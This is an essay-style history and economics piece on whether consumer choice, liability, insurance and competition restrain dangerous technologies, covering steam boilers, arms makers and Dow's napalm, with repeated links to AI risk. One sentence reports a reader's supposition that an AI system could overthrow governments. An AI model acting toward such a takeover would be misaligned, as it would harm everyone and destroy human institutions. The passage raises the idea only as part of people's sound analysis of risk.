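# Can markets restrain dangerous technologies? Consumer choice, competition and external costs from steam boilers to AI

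## What market feedback is and which costs escape it

Market feedback is any cost or gain that reaches a product's developer through buyers, rivals, lawsuits, insurers or investors because of how safe the product is. A firm with a dangerous product may lose customers, pay damages or be refused insurance, and a firm that foresees those losses has a reason to make the product safer before any government orders it to. The strength of that incentive is an old question in economics. It arose with steam boilers, leaded petrol and nuclear power, and has arisen again with artificial intelligence (AI), which could harm people who have never used it.

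### Five channels

All five channels have familiar forms. A household avoids a make of water heater that it has heard can burst. A competing manufacturer fits a safety valve, advertises it and wins the sale. A haulage company pays for the car its truck hit, and after a second crash its insurer raises the premium. For investors, the nearest everyday case is a house with a failing roof. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a Chicago-trained economist, explains that the owner gains by repairing the roof early, even if he plans to sell this year, because the repair raises the price a buyer will pay. Shareholders make the same calculation when a company faces future lawsuits.

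*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains when buyers alone are enough to make a firm careful. Its central term is the full price, which is the market price plus the accident losses the buyer expects to bear. Suppose a water heater costs 200 dollars to make, competition keeps its price equal to its cost, and it has a 5% chance of bursting and doing 1,000 dollars of damage to its owner's house. A valve costing 10 dollars cuts the chance to 1%. The full price is 250 dollars without the valve (200 plus 50) and 220 dollars with it (210 plus 10). Buyers who know the risk of each model choose the one with the valve, without any court having to intervene.

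The result changes if buyers know only how often heaters burst on average. A firm that fits the valve must charge 210 dollars for a heater that looks the same as a rival's at 200, so no firm fits it, and everyone buys the heater whose full price is 250. If buyers also believe the risk is half what it is, they think the full price is 225 and buy too many heaters. In Shavell's model, strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused whether or not the firm was careless, corrects both problems. The firm without the valve has to charge 250 dollars to cover its damages, while the firm with the valve charges 220, so buyers need to know only the price.

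### External cost

A burst heater floods the house of the person who bought it. But a truck can hit the car of someone who never hired the haulage company, and the company's customers have no selfish reason to prefer a firm with better brakes. An external cost, or negative externality, is harm from a product to people who neither make it nor buy it.

Suppose a product sells for 100, costs 80 to make and does 40 of harm to outsiders. The seller makes 20, so the sale goes ahead, but society loses 20 because the product is worth 100 to the buyer while production and harm total 120. Internalising the cost means making the firm count the 40 in its own decisions. Its cost per unit then rises to 120, so it stops selling to people who value the product at 100. It still sells to people who value the product at 130, and those sales leave society better off even after the harm.

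The English economist A. C. Pigou gave this idea its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. He built on Alfred Marshall's older notion of "external economies", as Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* recounts. Pigou compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to the country as a whole. His best-known case is factory smoke, which costs the neighbours money for washing, artificial light and damaged buildings. He also included the expense of a war, or of preparations against one, when a foreign investment leads to it. He wanted that expense deducted from the interest when calculating the country's gain, and he thought the result might well be negative.

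When a product harms a large group, buyers who belong to that group have little reason to restrain the seller for their own sakes. Suppose a service has 100 million subscribers, each of whom gains 20 dollars a month from it, and creates a danger to the whole world with an expected cost of 80 billion dollars a month. Each subscription then does 800 dollars of harm a month, spread over about eight billion people. A subscriber who cancels gives up 20 dollars of benefit a month to spare herself about one ten-millionth of a dollar of harm.

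Organising the subscribers would not help in this case. All the subscriptions together cause each person on Earth 10 dollars of harm a month, so even if the subscribers could bind one another to quit, each would give up 20 dollars of benefit to avoid 10 dollars of harm. If the harm were three times as large, they would gain by quitting together, but each would still do better by staying subscribed while the others quit. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes the same problem with a noisy bakery, whose customers would all prefer a quieter street but keep buying the cheaper bread.

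These sums assume that a subscriber counts only her own losses. Even slight concern for strangers could be enough to make her cancel. If her subscription does them 800 dollars of harm and brings her 20 dollars of benefit, she should cancel if she values a stranger's dollar at more than a fortieth of her own. But she would also have to know and believe the 800-dollar figure, and expect that cancelling would really reduce the danger.

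### Taxes and bargains

Pigou argued that no change in the contract between seller and buyer can remove an external cost, because the injured person is not a party to the contract. The state can remove it with a tax. Economists now call such a tax Pigouvian when it equals the external cost of one more unit; in the example above, it would be 40. Pigou's examples included the special taxes on alcohol, which he linked to the extra policemen and prisons that drinking makes necessary, and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motor cars wore out.

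Setting such a tax requires measuring the harm. Engineers can measure the wear on a road, but the expected harm from a disaster that has never happened is much harder to measure. If the disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars and its chance is one in 10,000 a year, the right tax is 1 billion dollars a year. If the chance is one in 100, the right tax is 100 billion dollars a year, and there is no record of past disasters to show which figure is closer. Pigou seems to have had doubts about even much easier cases. According to Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*, he did not believe that politicians would get the calculations right.

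Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the tax on different grounds. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because stopping a factory's smoke helps the neighbours but hurts the factory, and that the useful question is which harm is worse. In his example, a rancher's steers stray onto a farmer's land. One steer destroys 1 dollar of crops a year, two destroy 3 dollars, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10, so the third steer adds 3 dollars of damage. If the rancher must pay for damage, he keeps a third steer only when it earns him more than 3 dollars above its other costs. If he need not pay, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to give the steer up, and the rancher forgoes that money by keeping it. The third steer costs him 3 dollars under either rule, so the herd is the same size. With four steers, a fence at 9 dollars a year is cheaper than the damage, and one of the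 two men will pay for it.

The law decides which man pays the other, and it must do so clearly, since they cannot trade a right until they know who holds it. The example also assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Coase called this very unrealistic, since real bargainers have to find the people concerned, negotiate with them, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He accepted that government regulation might well work better than bargaining when smoke reaches a vast number of people. He added that officials are fallible and open to political pressure, and that leaving a harm alone sometimes costs least.

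A worldwide danger affects too many parties for them to negotiate easily. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* illustrates this with a bakery whose effects reach more and more people. A few neighbours can accept free bread in return for putting up with the noise. A whole city breathing the bakery's smoke cannot bargain with it, but the city has a government. No single government has authority over pollution that reaches every country. A reader commenting on the essay adds that people's rights against an AI system that overthrew governments would be worth little, because the system would destroy the institutions that enforce property rights.

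### Safety as a public good

Even if negotiation were free, people would have a reason not to pay for protection from a worldwide danger. Such protection is a public good, because one person's benefit from it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who have not paid. Paul Samuelson set out the theory of public goods in 1954. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) recounts his conclusion that no decentralised system of prices could set the right amount of such a good, because each person gains by pretending to want it less than they do.

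*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this to AI companies. A company that takes a safety measure bears the cost, while everyone benefits, including its rivals. Suppose a measure costs 1 billion dollars and lowers the expected harm to the world by 8 billion, or about a dollar per person. A company with 100 million customers could collect at most 100 million dollars from them for their own protection. Even that would be hard to collect, because customers who switch to a cheaper rival are still protected. The company therefore doesn't buy the measure, even though it is worth eight times its cost.

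Much of what people call AI safety, however, is an ordinary private good, like the valve on the heater. A system that does not delete its owner's files protects the person who pays for it. Even a public good may need only one funder. Blomquist and colleagues point to what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, an actor that gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. A state whose citizens stood to suffer a quarter of the harm would gain 2 billion dollars from the measure just described, so it could sensibly pay the full cost of 1 billion itself. This gives a large state a reason to act, but no company is in the same position. The same paper warns that great powers acting separately may provoke one another into racing.

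### Four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should rely on rules set in advance. His answer depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Together with the heater and the truck, his list suggests four conditions for market feedback: the buyer bears the harm or cares about it, someone can trace the harm to the firm, the harm appears early enough to correct course, and the firm can pay for it.

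Tracing a harm does little unless a lawsuit is also worth bringing. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim has lost 100 but doesn't sue because it would cost him 200. If the firm had expected a suit, it would have spent 1 on care, cutting the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%. The expected cost to society, including legal fees, would then have fallen from 100 to 4. The same problem easily arises when harm is spread thinly over many people, because each person's loss may be smaller than the cost of suing.

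Timing matters because reputation works through repeated dealings. Pigou noticed that a tenant known for leaving land in good condition gets better terms on his next lease, but he discounted the effect because leases come years apart. Investors can shorten the wait by valuing a company less before the harm happens, but only if they foresee the harm and expect the company to pay for it. A firm worth 1 billion dollars that risks doing 100 billion dollars of harm is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because it can lose no more than its 1 billion.

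The channels do not all depend on the same conditions. A court can make a firm pay for harm even if its customers ignore the harm, and well-informed customers can take their business elsewhere when no court could hold the firm liable. Who is hurt largely determines how many of the conditions hold.

| Who suffers the harm | Does the buyer bear it? | Can anyone trace it? | Does it show in time? | Can the firm pay? |
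|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer (a burst water heater) | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Identifiable bystanders (a car hit by a truck) | No | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Everyone (a worldwide danger) | About one eight-billionth | Often not | Perhaps not | No |

One product can do all three kinds of harm, and good feedback about one kind is no evidence of feedback about the others. Weak feedback also doesn't prove that a regulator would do better. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) assumed that the regulator knows too little about the risk and that firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. He found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

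### The question about AI

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. According to the report, companies have less incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Its example is a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product doesn't include.

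Bengio and colleagues also give reason to doubt that market feedback works well between a developer and its own customers, where it should work best. Developers know what safety problems arose in development and how a model performed in internal tests, but outsiders often do not, and tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. A company choosing an AI model is therefore much like the household that cannot tell which heater has the valve. Bystanders may have difficulty in the courts because responsibility is divided among the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model, the firm that deploys it and the user. They consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can handle this. Harm may also cross borders, and firms can move to avoid stricter rules.

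Competition put the valve on sale in the heater market, but among AI developers it may work against safety, since a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. The passage is hedged throughout and rests more on economic reasoning than on measurements of how buyers, insurers or investors have behaved. According to the passage, several leading developers have also voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work over time. The developers may have done so because they feared losing customers, because they feared regulation, or because of their employees' convictions. It is still unclear how much of the harm that AI does to people who aren't its developers' customers comes back to those developers as lost sales, damages, higher insurance premiums or a lower share price, and whether it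 does so early enough to change what they build.

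## Steam boilers, 1816 to 1914: passengers, owners and insurers

Market feedback had an unusually good chance of working on steamboats, because a burst boiler could kill the passengers and also the captain, who in the early years often owned a share of the boat. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, when the *Washington* blew the end off a cylinder near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded nearly all the crew. Over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 boats blew up on Western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths at about 3,270 between 1816 and 1848.

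In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian John G. Burke took these losses as evidence that owners' self-interest could not protect the public, and credited federal law with the improvement that followed. In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux" (1994), Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi objected that travel was becoming safer per mile well before any effective law.

### Why boilers burst

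A typical boiler on a Western boat was a wrought-iron cylinder 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick. Steam pushes outward on the shell, and the pull on each square inch of iron is the pressure times the boiler's radius divided by the thickness of the plate. At 110 pounds per square inch, which Congress later made the legal maximum, the pull is 9,240 pounds (110 × 21 ÷ 0.25). If rust halves the plate's thickness, the pull doubles. According to the trade magazine Design World, rust is the most common cause of boiler explosions.

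On riverboats, the usual problem was low water in the boilers. Water keeps a boiler's iron fairly cool, and without it the iron over the fire overheats and weakens. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped. Crews kept the fires going at the dock because raising steam again at every landing wasted time. The water level fell as the boilers steamed, so most explosions happened at or near docks.

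Speed was much of a steamboat's appeal to customers. Kuenker, in a dissertation on steam disasters, describes how boats and locomotives seemed to shrink distances. The high-pressure engine also suited a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skilled labour. Up to about 1832, low-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, had injured more people, so the high-pressure engine was not clearly more dangerous. Many people blamed accidents on races between captains, but Langlois and colleagues consider that debatable.

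Steamboat travel grew despite the danger. Passengers on the Western rivers travelled about 31 million miles in 1825 and 1.24 billion in 1851. Their choice may have been sensible, because stagecoaches and ocean ships were probably more dangerous. The death rate per mile from explosions was of the same order as the death rate per mile in American cars for most of the twentieth century, although the steamboat figure leaves out fires and collisions with sunken trees.

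### What passengers and owners could do about it

A passenger choosing between two boats could not see the water level in the boilers or the thickness of the plates, just as the household cannot tell which heater has the valve. Engineers often knew little more, since some had served apprenticeships of only three months. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf. A captain who saw the explosion reported that the boat's engineer had turned down a pamphlet on explosions that day, saying that he understood his business.

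The passengers most exposed to the boilers were also the least able to pay for a safer boat. Deck passengers paid the lowest fares and travelled close to the machinery. When flues collapsed on the *St. Louis* in 1850, one newspaper counted nine deck passengers, seven crew and one cabin passenger among the 17 dead, according to US Deadly Events' *1850 — May 23, steamboat St. Louis flue collapse, MS River*.

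Owners could lose their boat in an explosion, but many owned only a share of it. Suppose closer supervision of the engineer costs 100 dollars a year and prevents an expected 300 dollars of damage. A sole owner would gain 200 dollars. A partner with a one-fifth share who did the work alone would spend 100 dollars to save himself 60, so he leaves it to the others. The average boat on the Western rivers was also little more than three years old, so owners had few seasons to recover the cost of building a reputation for safety.

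Two of the four conditions for market feedback held fairly well. Explosions were immediately visible and frequent enough for owners to learn from them, and it was clear which boat had exploded, though the cause was less clear. Passengers, who were the buyers, bore the harm but could not judge the risk. Owners paid for almost none of the harm, because they were typically too poor to pay damages and victims rarely sued.

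Explosions also hurt people who had never bought a ticket for the boat that exploded. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes one of the *Knoxville*'s boilers passing through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landing in the ladies' cabin of the next. Those passengers would have been in danger even if they had chosen the safest vessel on the river.

### Experiments and two Acts

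Part of the problem was ignorance about why boilers exploded. Some engineers believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Knowledge of the causes was a public good, so no single owner had much reason to pay for the research.

After the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis in February 1830 and killed about 60 people, the House of Representatives asked Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to investigate. Boat owners refused to help his investigators and told them the matter was none of the government's business. Ingham then offered about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts that had already begun its own inquiry.

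The Institute's team, under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, built a small glass boiler to compare the true water level with the gauge reading. They built a larger iron boiler inside a brick furnace, and burst others in a quarry outside the city. They found that water did not break up into explosive gas. Pumping water into a hot boiler lowered the pressure, although a respected engineer had claimed that it made the boiler explode. A slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden rise. French law required alloy plugs that were meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but the team found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out and spoil the plug.

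Congress had the results by 1837, but few people on the rivers read them. Outside the Institute's own journal, 500 copies of the report were printed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues treat that year as the turning point in popular understanding.

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing at least 150 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that summer. Owners had to have their boilers inspected twice a year. The inspector's only income from the work was the 5 dollars the owner paid for each visit, and the Act gave him no standard to apply. Inspections were often careless and sometimes fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, which should have helped victims in court, but few of them sued. According to a U.S. Congress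 document from about 1840, the Act had improved safety somewhat but fell far short of what was needed. The document lists 41 accidents on Western waters in 1839. That figure must include many fires, collisions and sinkings, because the yearly rates in Langlois and colleagues imply only seven boiler explosions.

The Act of 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to fill each passenger boat's boilers with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Boats needed an adequate water supply to the boilers and a safety valve in a locked case, so that nobody could tie it down for more speed. The government now paid the inspectors, as western owners had asked. These owners also supported licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have let owners stop hiring cheap,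 unqualified engineers, which each had done because the others did.

Regulators also made mistakes. By 1855 the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard, which used a fusible alloy to warn of overheating, on hundreds of boats. It apparently worked poorly, and engineers called it a humbug and resisted it until the Treasury's programme collapsed in the early 1860s, as Bernhardt recounts.

### How much the law achieved

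Burke relies on the number of people killed, while his critics rely on the risk per mile. The table combines yearly figures for the Western rivers from Langlois and colleagues, and counts the miles travelled by both passengers and crew.

| | 1825–1838 | 1839–1852 | 1853–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions per year | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Deaths per year | 67 | 111 | 72 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 25 | 9 | 2.3 |
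| Deaths per billion person-miles | 265 | 92 | 28 |

Between the first two periods, deaths per year rose by about two thirds while deaths per mile fell by about two thirds. Newspaper readers read about more disasters even as each journey became safer. The totals are uncertain. These figures imply about 1,700 deaths on the Western rivers from 1825 to 1848, whereas Hunter's total is 3,270. Deaths in the earlier years and in the 45 explosions elsewhere do not easily account for the difference.

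Langlois and colleagues then estimated the effect of each Act, allowing for the age of the fleet and the crowding of the boats. Explosions per mile fell by about 16% a year throughout, and by about a further 65% after the Act of 1852. When they reran the estimate with a false start date of 1848 or 1850 for the law, the extra drop was no longer statistically significant, which is some evidence that the law caused it. They found no significant effect from the Act of 1838. Explosions per mile did fall by more than half between the six years up to 1838 and the six years after, but in their model that fall is part of the general trend.

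Without the Act of 1852, they expected explosion rates that work out at about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860. There were 47. At ten deaths an explosion, the difference is more than 800 lives. The gap was narrowing, however, and if the earlier trend had continued, the boats would have reached the actual rate of 1860 by about 1864. The Act may therefore have brought about several years early an improvement that would have happened anyway, though this assumes that owners would have kept learning at the same pace.

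It is harder to say how much of the earlier improvement came from private incentives. Owners adopted better equipment before 1852, including glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler heads and the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boilers while the boat was docked. But the statistical trend only tracks change over time, so it would reflect the effects of publicly funded research as readily as those of owners' fear of losing their boats. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than federal rules.

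They also argue that ownership became more concentrated, which would have given owners more reason to supervise their crews. Their figures support this only after 1840. The share of boats with a single owner fell from 19% in 1830 to 17% in 1840, then rose to 27% in 1860, but explosions per mile had already fallen steeply in the 1830s. The paper is a first draft, and its passenger and crew miles for 1830, the most dangerous year in its data, appear to be a copying error. They are identical to those for 1828, although tonnage had grown by more than a quarter.

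### Insurance joined to inspection

The Act of 1852 did nothing for factories. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* described state supervision of boilers on land in 1869 as so inefficient that it amounted to almost nothing. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in June 1866, offered factory owners a private alternative. The idea came from a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. According to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, by the company itself (now called HSB), the club reasoned that good materials and regular inspection would prevent explosions, and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality.

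Because the insurer paid for explosions under its guarantee, it had a financial reason to inspect carefully. Suppose an explosion would cost a factory 10,000 dollars and the chance of one is one in 200 a year, so the expected annual loss is 50 dollars. A 10-dollar inspection finds the weak plates, and once the owner has repaired them, the chance falls to one in 1,000 and the expected loss to 10 dollars. The insurer can then cover the boiler for a little over 20 dollars, plus its office costs. An inspector who passes a bad boiler adds 40 dollars a year to his employer's expected claims. Under the Act of 1838, by contrast, an inspector could collect his 5 dollars and lose nothing when the boiler burst. Some proposals for AI would have insurers act as private regulators in much the same way.

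The surviving evidence on results is thin but favourable. In April 1869 Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report for one month. Of 2,500 boilers in its care, one, in Providence, had suffered slight damage, and the company sent an inspector and paid for the repair. That was a good month, but the company was reporting on itself, and owners who invited an inspector in were probably more careful than the rest. In Missouri in 2023 the company's losses on boiler and machinery cover were also low, at 3.43% of premiums, according to the Missouri Department of Insurance's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. That fits a business that spends its premiums on preventing claims, but it could also reflect high prices or a lucky year.

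Britain offers better evidence that insurers could do this work. Its government left boiler safety to industrialists, while France set standards and had its Mining Administration enforce them. Fressoz, in *Political economy of safety standards*, finds that the specialised British insurers had significantly more resources than the French officials. The insurers could presumably examine boilers more often, and they were free to drop a device that failed, as the French plug had failed in Philadelphia.

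### Why binding codes followed

Insurers could inspect only the boilers of owners who chose to insure with them. History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology* reports more than 1,200 boiler explosions in the United States between 1880 and 1890, well after Hartford had opened. Private inspection had thus left a great many dangerous boilers in use. Because the number of boilers was also growing, we cannot tell from this count whether the average boiler was becoming safer.

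In 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Workers there had less choice than steamboat passengers, because they could avoid the boiler only by giving up their jobs. The people who bought the shoes faced no risk from it and could not easily learn how the factory raised its steam. A factory owner deciding whether to pay for inspection could therefore ignore much of the harm an explosion would cause, unless his workers demanded higher wages for the danger or a court made him pay damages.

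Massachusetts issued boiler rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a code in 1914. The society could not compel anyone to follow its code, so the code became binding where states wrote it into law. A code could also govern how a boiler was built, before an inspector had to look for flaws hidden inside its joints. Private companies already had much of the knowledge behind such rules. HSB's *The Company* claims that its "Hartford Standards" had quickly become the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. State law could impose such requirements on owners who had never wanted insurance.

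## Weapons, 1914 to 2016: when the customer is a state

A government wants the bombs it buys to explode, whereas no buyer of a steam boiler wanted it to burst. The government therefore prefers the maker whose bombs explode most reliably. It may insist on a fuse that protects its own soldiers, much as a household wants a valve on its water heater. But its purchases give the maker little reason to spare the people the bombs fall on, and may reward the maker for harming them more effectively.

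Arms also impose an external cost before anyone fires them. If Chile buys a battleship, Peru becomes less safe. Peru may then buy submarines, which take away part of the safety Chile paid for, and both countries can end up poorer and no more secure. They would gain by agreeing not to buy, and an arms treaty is the kind of bargain Coase imagined between the farmer and the rancher. But no court can make a sovereign state keep it, and each side has to worry that the other is arming in secret.

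### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, described this process with two equations in *Arms and Insecurity* (1949):

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms spending of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which that spending changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and l measures how strongly the second reacts to the first's. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly the burden of expense reduces each country's spending, an effect that grows as spending rises. The constants g and h represent the grievances or ambitions that would make each country arm even if its rival had no weapons, and goodwill makes them negative.

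Suppose each country spends 6 billion dollars a year, a and b are 0.5, and g and h are 3 billion. If neither reacts to the other, expense cuts spending by 3 billion a year, grievance adds 3 billion, and spending stays at 6 billion. If both react mildly, with k and l at 0.2, the rival's 6 billion adds 1.2 billion, so each country spends 7.2 billion the next year. The increases then shrink, and spending settles at 10 billion. If k and l are 0.6 instead, the rival's arms add more than expense takes away, and the increases grow every year.

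| Year | Each country's spending with mild reactions (0.2) | Each country's spending with strong reactions (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 1 | 7.2 billion | 9.6 billion |
| 2 | 8.0 billion | 13.6 billion |
| 5 | 9.3 billion | 28.0 billion |
| 10 | 9.9 billion | 63.4 billion |

In general, spending settles if a times b is greater than k times l. Here a times b is 0.25, while k times l is 0.04 with mild reactions and 0.36 with strong ones. Strong reactions can also speed up disarmament. If k and l stay at 0.6 but goodwill lowers g and h to minus 1 billion, two countries that start at 6 billion cut their spending to 5.6 billion the next year and keep cutting until they reach zero. Two countries that start above 10 billion still keep increasing their spending.

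Richardson found that between 1909 and 1913, the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew faster as they became larger, as they would in a runaway arms race. But five years of budgets are slim evidence, and the coefficients in his model are fixed, whereas governments can change their minds. Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

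The equations have no term for arms makers. A private seller could still speed up the race by making governments more afraid of each other's purchases, which raises k and l, or by persuading them that they need more weapons regardless of what the other side buys, which raises g and h.

### What the Nye Committee found

After the First World War, many Americans came to suspect that arms makers, the "merchants of death", had helped bring their country into it. The Senate appointed a special committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate the industry. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the committee held 93 hearings between September 1934 and February 1936 and questioned more than 200 witnesses.

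The Nye Committee (1936) found that almost every American arms company it investigated had at times won orders by, in effect, bribing foreign officials or their friends. The heads of some companies apparently did not know about this, and their agents did it partly to match European competitors. A large sale to one country, whether or not a bribe had secured it, frightened its neighbours and led them to order arms too.

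Company letters showed how this worked. After the war Chile bought a battle fleet from the British firm Vickers. The American firm Electric Boat sold submarines to Peru, even though its president had recognised that the arms would not ensure a Peruvian victory and would tend to bring a conflict closer. When American diplomats helped Chile and Peru restore relations, an Electric Boat vice-president complained to Vickers that this had slowed Peru's orders. In China, a Boeing agent who sold ten planes to the government in Canton reported that the sale was stimulating business with the rival government in Nanking.

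In Richardson's mild example, suppose a salesman's warnings raise one country's g from 3 billion to 5.1 billion. Its spending eventually rises from 10 billion to 15 billion, and its rival's rises from 10 billion to 12 billion. The rival's extra 2 billion a year is an external cost of the first country's purchases, but it is also extra revenue for a company that sells to both sides. Such a company gains from the alarm its product causes, so market feedback works in the wrong direction.

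The committee found no record of any arms company supporting a proposal to limit armaments, and many examples of companies opposing one. An agent of the American shipbuilders claimed credit for the failure of the Geneva naval conference of 1927. At the time, the three largest yards held $53.7 million in cruiser orders that an agreement would have cut. His claim is weak evidence, because his employers wanted to hear it. Governments could sometimes agree despite such opposition, and the committee credited the Washington conference of 1922 with stopping a naval arms race.

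The American government was a weak customer even on price, where its interest was clear. The Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) lists shipbuilders' profits of about 22% to 37% on six cruisers, though these were the companies' own figures and the committee lacked the staff to check them. The committee found no hard competition for most of the $130 million in contracts that private yards received in 1933. The Navy had never examined the builders' costs. Its bargaining position was worse in wartime, because it could not do without the ships.

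The committee could not show that arms makers had caused a war, and it acknowledged that its evidence did not show that wars had started solely because of them. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that the committee found little support for the theory that a conspiracy drew the United States into the First World War. Chile and Peru had a territorial dispute before anyone sold them submarines. Salesmen had reason to exaggerate their influence when they wrote to head office. The committee worked mainly from the files of American companies, which sold mostly to South America and China, although it thought that European makers mattered more to the peace of the West.

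Four of the committee's seven members, including Nye, recommended nationalising the industry, while three preferred stricter supervision, according to the Press Association's *Munition Makers* (April 1936). Congress did not nationalise it. According to the U.S. Senate, the investigation ended when the Senate cut off its funding after Nye suggested that the late President Woodrow Wilson had withheld information from Congress. The investigation did inspire three neutrality acts. Under public ownership, arms salesmen would no longer have profited from spreading fear, but governments would still have had their own reasons to arm. The American army already made its own rifles and field artillery.

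### Dow Chemical and napalm

Most of the large companies that supplied the American forces sold mainly to civilians, as the Nye Committee had observed. People who objected to a weapon could therefore put pressure on its maker. Dow Chemical was a good target because it made both Saran Wrap, a kitchen film, and napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to what it burns. In early 1966, Dow and another company received an Air Force contract for 75,000 tons of a new version of napalm for use in Vietnam (Ledbetter, 2011, *Efficiency in death*).

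Protests began that spring, when campaigners in Redwood City, California, put a measure on the ballot to stop napalm production on city land and pickets appeared outside Dow's offices in New York. They soon spread to universities, where Dow was recruiting. At Harvard in October 1967, students held a recruiter in a laboratory room for seven hours. When police clubbed demonstrators at the University of Wisconsin that month, 75 protesters and 10 officers were injured, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*. Opponents also organised a national boycott of Dow's other products. Users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT tried a boycott too, in 2026, over military use.

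Even with little support, the boycott could have cost Dow more revenue than napalm brought in. Time's *Dow Drops Napalm* put napalm at about half of 1% of the company's annual sales of 1.6 billion dollars, or roughly 8 million dollars. A 1% fall in Dow's other sales would have cost it about 16 million dollars, twice as much. But Dow's president, H. D. Doan, wrote in 1967 that the company could detect no effect on its sales. One likely reason is that many of Dow's more than 800 products went to other industries, and few households bought those directly.

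Recruitment also held up, according to Dow. The company planned more than 11,000 interviews at 330 colleges that school year, and Doan reported that the number was higher than the year before, with no decline in the quality of the students. He conceded that Dow might have lost some outstanding future scientists and that some shareholders had sold their stock in protest, though he could not gauge the effect. These claims come from a company that wanted to appear unharmed, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database also relies only on Dow's word that recruitment remained stable.

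Dow's managers still took the protests seriously. Ledbetter quotes an executive who feared at the end of 1966 that Dow would come out of the war with the "Merchants of Death" label that had stuck to the chemical company du Pont. The directors reconsidered the contract and decided to continue it. Doan argued that a company able to supply soldiers in wartime should do so, and that it should support an elected government, which he regarded as responsive to the public. In May 1968 opponents of the war told the board what napalm did to people, but the board renewed the contract.

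Accounts differ on why Dow stopped making napalm in 1969. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Dow lost its bid for a new contract in June, and it is unclear whether the protests had anything to do with it. *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, an article in the Beachcomber, a local California newspaper, attributes the decision to bad publicity. The accounts could both be partly right, since Dow could have bid too high on purpose to leave without offending the government. No published bid settles the question. Dow left so quietly that students at Notre Dame locked up one of its recruiters over napalm after production had ended.

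The government soon had another supplier. *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* (Newsreel, 1970), an activist's list of military contracts, lists two orders with American Electric of La Mirada, California. The first, in July 1969, was for 4.5 million pounds of napalm loaded into bomb cases. The second, in October, was for $9.2 million worth of firebombs filled with napalm. That was well above the figure of about $5 million that Doan had given for a year of Dow's production, although it included the bombs themselves.

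Some companies do seem to have given in to public pressure. According to EBSCO, protests and negative publicity had led other manufacturers to stop making napalm, while Dow carried on. But the Air Force still wanted napalm despite the campaign, so whenever one company left, another that minded the publicity less could take the order.

### Textron and cluster munitions

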